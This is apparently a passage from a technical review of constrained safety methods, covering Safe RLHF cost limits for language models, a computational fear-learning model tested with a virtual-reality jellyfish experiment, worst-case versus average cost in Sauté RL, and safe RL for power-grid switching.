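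Training then maximises the expected reward while keeping the expected cost at or below a limit. According to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), the designers would ideally keep the cost of every possible reply below zero, but that is too hard to train, so they limit the average instead. Safe replies can then offset harmful ones. For example, nine replies with a cost of -3 and one with a cost of 20 have an average cost of -0.7, which satisfies a limit of zero.

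Several later methods tighten the limit on average cost or replace it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires a statistical guarantee that the safety constraint holds. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method called RAD, which constrains the distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model is producing a reply.

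The cost model can also overestimate the harm in safe replies. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that when people compare two harmless replies, the cost model must still give one of them a higher cost. It can also assign high costs to alarming words regardless of context. The cost model from *Safe RLHF* scored two example safe replies at 0.80 and 0.70 and classed both as unsafe, while a cost model trained directly on safety labels scored them at 0.05 and 0.35. Inflated costs, weighted by the multiplier, add a penalty to harmless answers, so training can make a language model less helpful without making it any safer.

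*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit. The three-policy example shows why this can work where a fixed penalty on every unit of cost fails. If the penalty is 2 for each unit of average cost above the limit, X scores 10 - 2 × 2 = 6, Y scores 6, and the mixture incurs no penalty and scores 7.33. The mixture scores highest with any penalty above 4/3. However, the penalty depends on the average cost over many replies, so the trainer could not attach it to each reply as a reward.

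*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) later extended the two-model design to systems that handle images as well as text. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the constrained objective as standard and reuses published reward and cost models to train a small language model.

### A fear system whose influence changes

The brain may also keep an estimate of harm that gains cannot cancel. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, whose final version appeared in October 2025, modelled fear as a second learner beside an ordinary one. The ordinary learner has Q-values for the net of rewards and punishments. The fear learner sees only the negative part of the reward, and it estimates how much pain to expect in each state. Its prediction adds to the score of withdrawing:

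score of withdrawing = (1 - ω) × its advantage + ω × expected pain

Other actions receive only the first term. The weight ω sets how much fear counts. Suppose approaching has an advantage of 0, withdrawing has an advantage of -0.2, and the expected pain is 0.3. Withdrawing scores 0.05 when ω = 0.5, so the agent withdraws, but it scores -0.10 when ω = 0.2, so the agent approaches.

In the flexible version, ω rises and falls with the agent's uncertainty. It is a running average of the size of the agent's prediction errors, multiplied by a constant and capped at 1. Fear has the most influence while outcomes still surprise the agent, and less once they become predictable.

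In the main simulation, an agent crossed a grid with a goal worth 1 and painful cells worth -0.1, and one move in ten was random. Mahajan and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes and averaged over ten runs. Of three fixed weights (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9), 0.5 led to the least pain but needed more steps than 0.1. At 0.9 the agent lost track of the goal and did badly on both measures. An agent with a flexible weight was almost as safe as the one with 0.5 and much faster. Its weight settled at 0.42 because the random moves kept producing errors.

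They tuned the flexible agent's two settings separately for each grid, and they claim only that suitable settings exist. The comparison included no fixed weight between 0.1 and 0.5, so some of the flexible agent's advantage might come from a better average level of fear rather than from changes over time. Fear had an obvious drawback in a T-shaped maze, where one arm held a reward of 0.1 and the other held a reward of 1 behind at least 0.5 of pain. The ordinary learner chose the two arms about equally often, while agents with more fear increasingly chose the small reward.

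In the human experiment, 28 volunteers each met a virtual-reality jellyfish in 240 trials and either touched it or pulled back. A wrong choice usually brought an electric shock. For two of the four jellyfish colours, the right action avoided the shock 80% of the time throughout. For the other two, shocks came half the time whatever the volunteer did in the first half of the experiment, but the right action began to work in the second half. Volunteers received 89 shocks on average, compared with an expected 120 from guessing and about 66 from perfect choices.

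Mahajan and colleagues fitted four models to the data. The scores below estimate how badly each model predicts new data, so lower is better.

| Model | Choices | Choices and reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 8201.5 | 12539.1 |
| Adding a constant bias towards one action | 7960.0 | 12303.0 |
| Adding fear with a fixed weight | 7947.8 | 12296.4 |
| Adding fear with a flexible weight | 7863.8 | 12205.5 |

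The constant bias improved the fit most. Fixed fear added little, and making it flexible helped considerably more. But in direct tests of behaviour, the bias towards withdrawing in the first half narrowly missed significance (p = 0.0504), and its expected decline when the jellyfish became controllable did not appear (p = 0.76). Uncertainty also only fell during the experiment, so any influence that fades with practice could look like flexible fear.

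The volunteers could avoid shocks but not earn rewards, so the experiment did not test the trade-off from the simulations. Mahajan and colleagues do not argue that a separate fear system is necessary. They acknowledge that an ordinary learner that is more sensitive to punishment might behave similarly, and suggest that fear may be how the brain implements that sensitivity.

### What a limit leaves open

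Wang and Uchibe's contrast between preventing violations and learning from them fits the multiplier methods poorly, because the penalty for harm starts at zero and rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit. Constrained agents and Deep MaxPain's successors both learn from harm during training, but only the constrained agents have a numerical limit that someone can check. Deep MaxPain's successors collided less in simulated mazes, but their design doesn't specify how many collisions are acceptable.

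The limit usually applies to the average cost across runs. An agent that causes a cost of 2 on every run meets a limit of 2, and so does an agent that causes a cost of 200 on one run in a hundred and none on the rest. *Saute RL* reports how far the worst runs can be from the average in a simulated driving task. The two right-hand columns of the table give the cost that the worst tenth and the worst hundredth of runs exceeded during training.

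| Method | Task reward | Average cost | Worst tenth | Worst hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 2.96 | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| Ordinary multiplier | 2.91 | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| Multiplier of Stooke and colleagues | 2.91 | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Method based on the average of the worst runs | 2.72 | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Stooke and colleagues' multiplier had a lower average cost than the ordinary multiplier but a higher cost in the worst 1% of runs. Sauté is designed to keep cost within the limit on almost every run, and it lost about 5% of the task reward.

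An agent can also stay within its cost limit while causing harm that the cost doesn't fully measure. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, trained an agent to switch lines in a simulated power grid, with one critic for performance and another for safety. Real grids must keep voltages and line loads within bounds at every moment, but Zhang and colleagues converted these hard limits into a cost because strict limits leave a learning agent little room to explore. Their agent earned more reward, kept the grid running longer and had a lower safety cost than the agents it was compared with. The cost starts from the share of grid points with a bad voltage and the share of overloaded lines, so a line at 101% of its capacity adds as much as a line at 200%.
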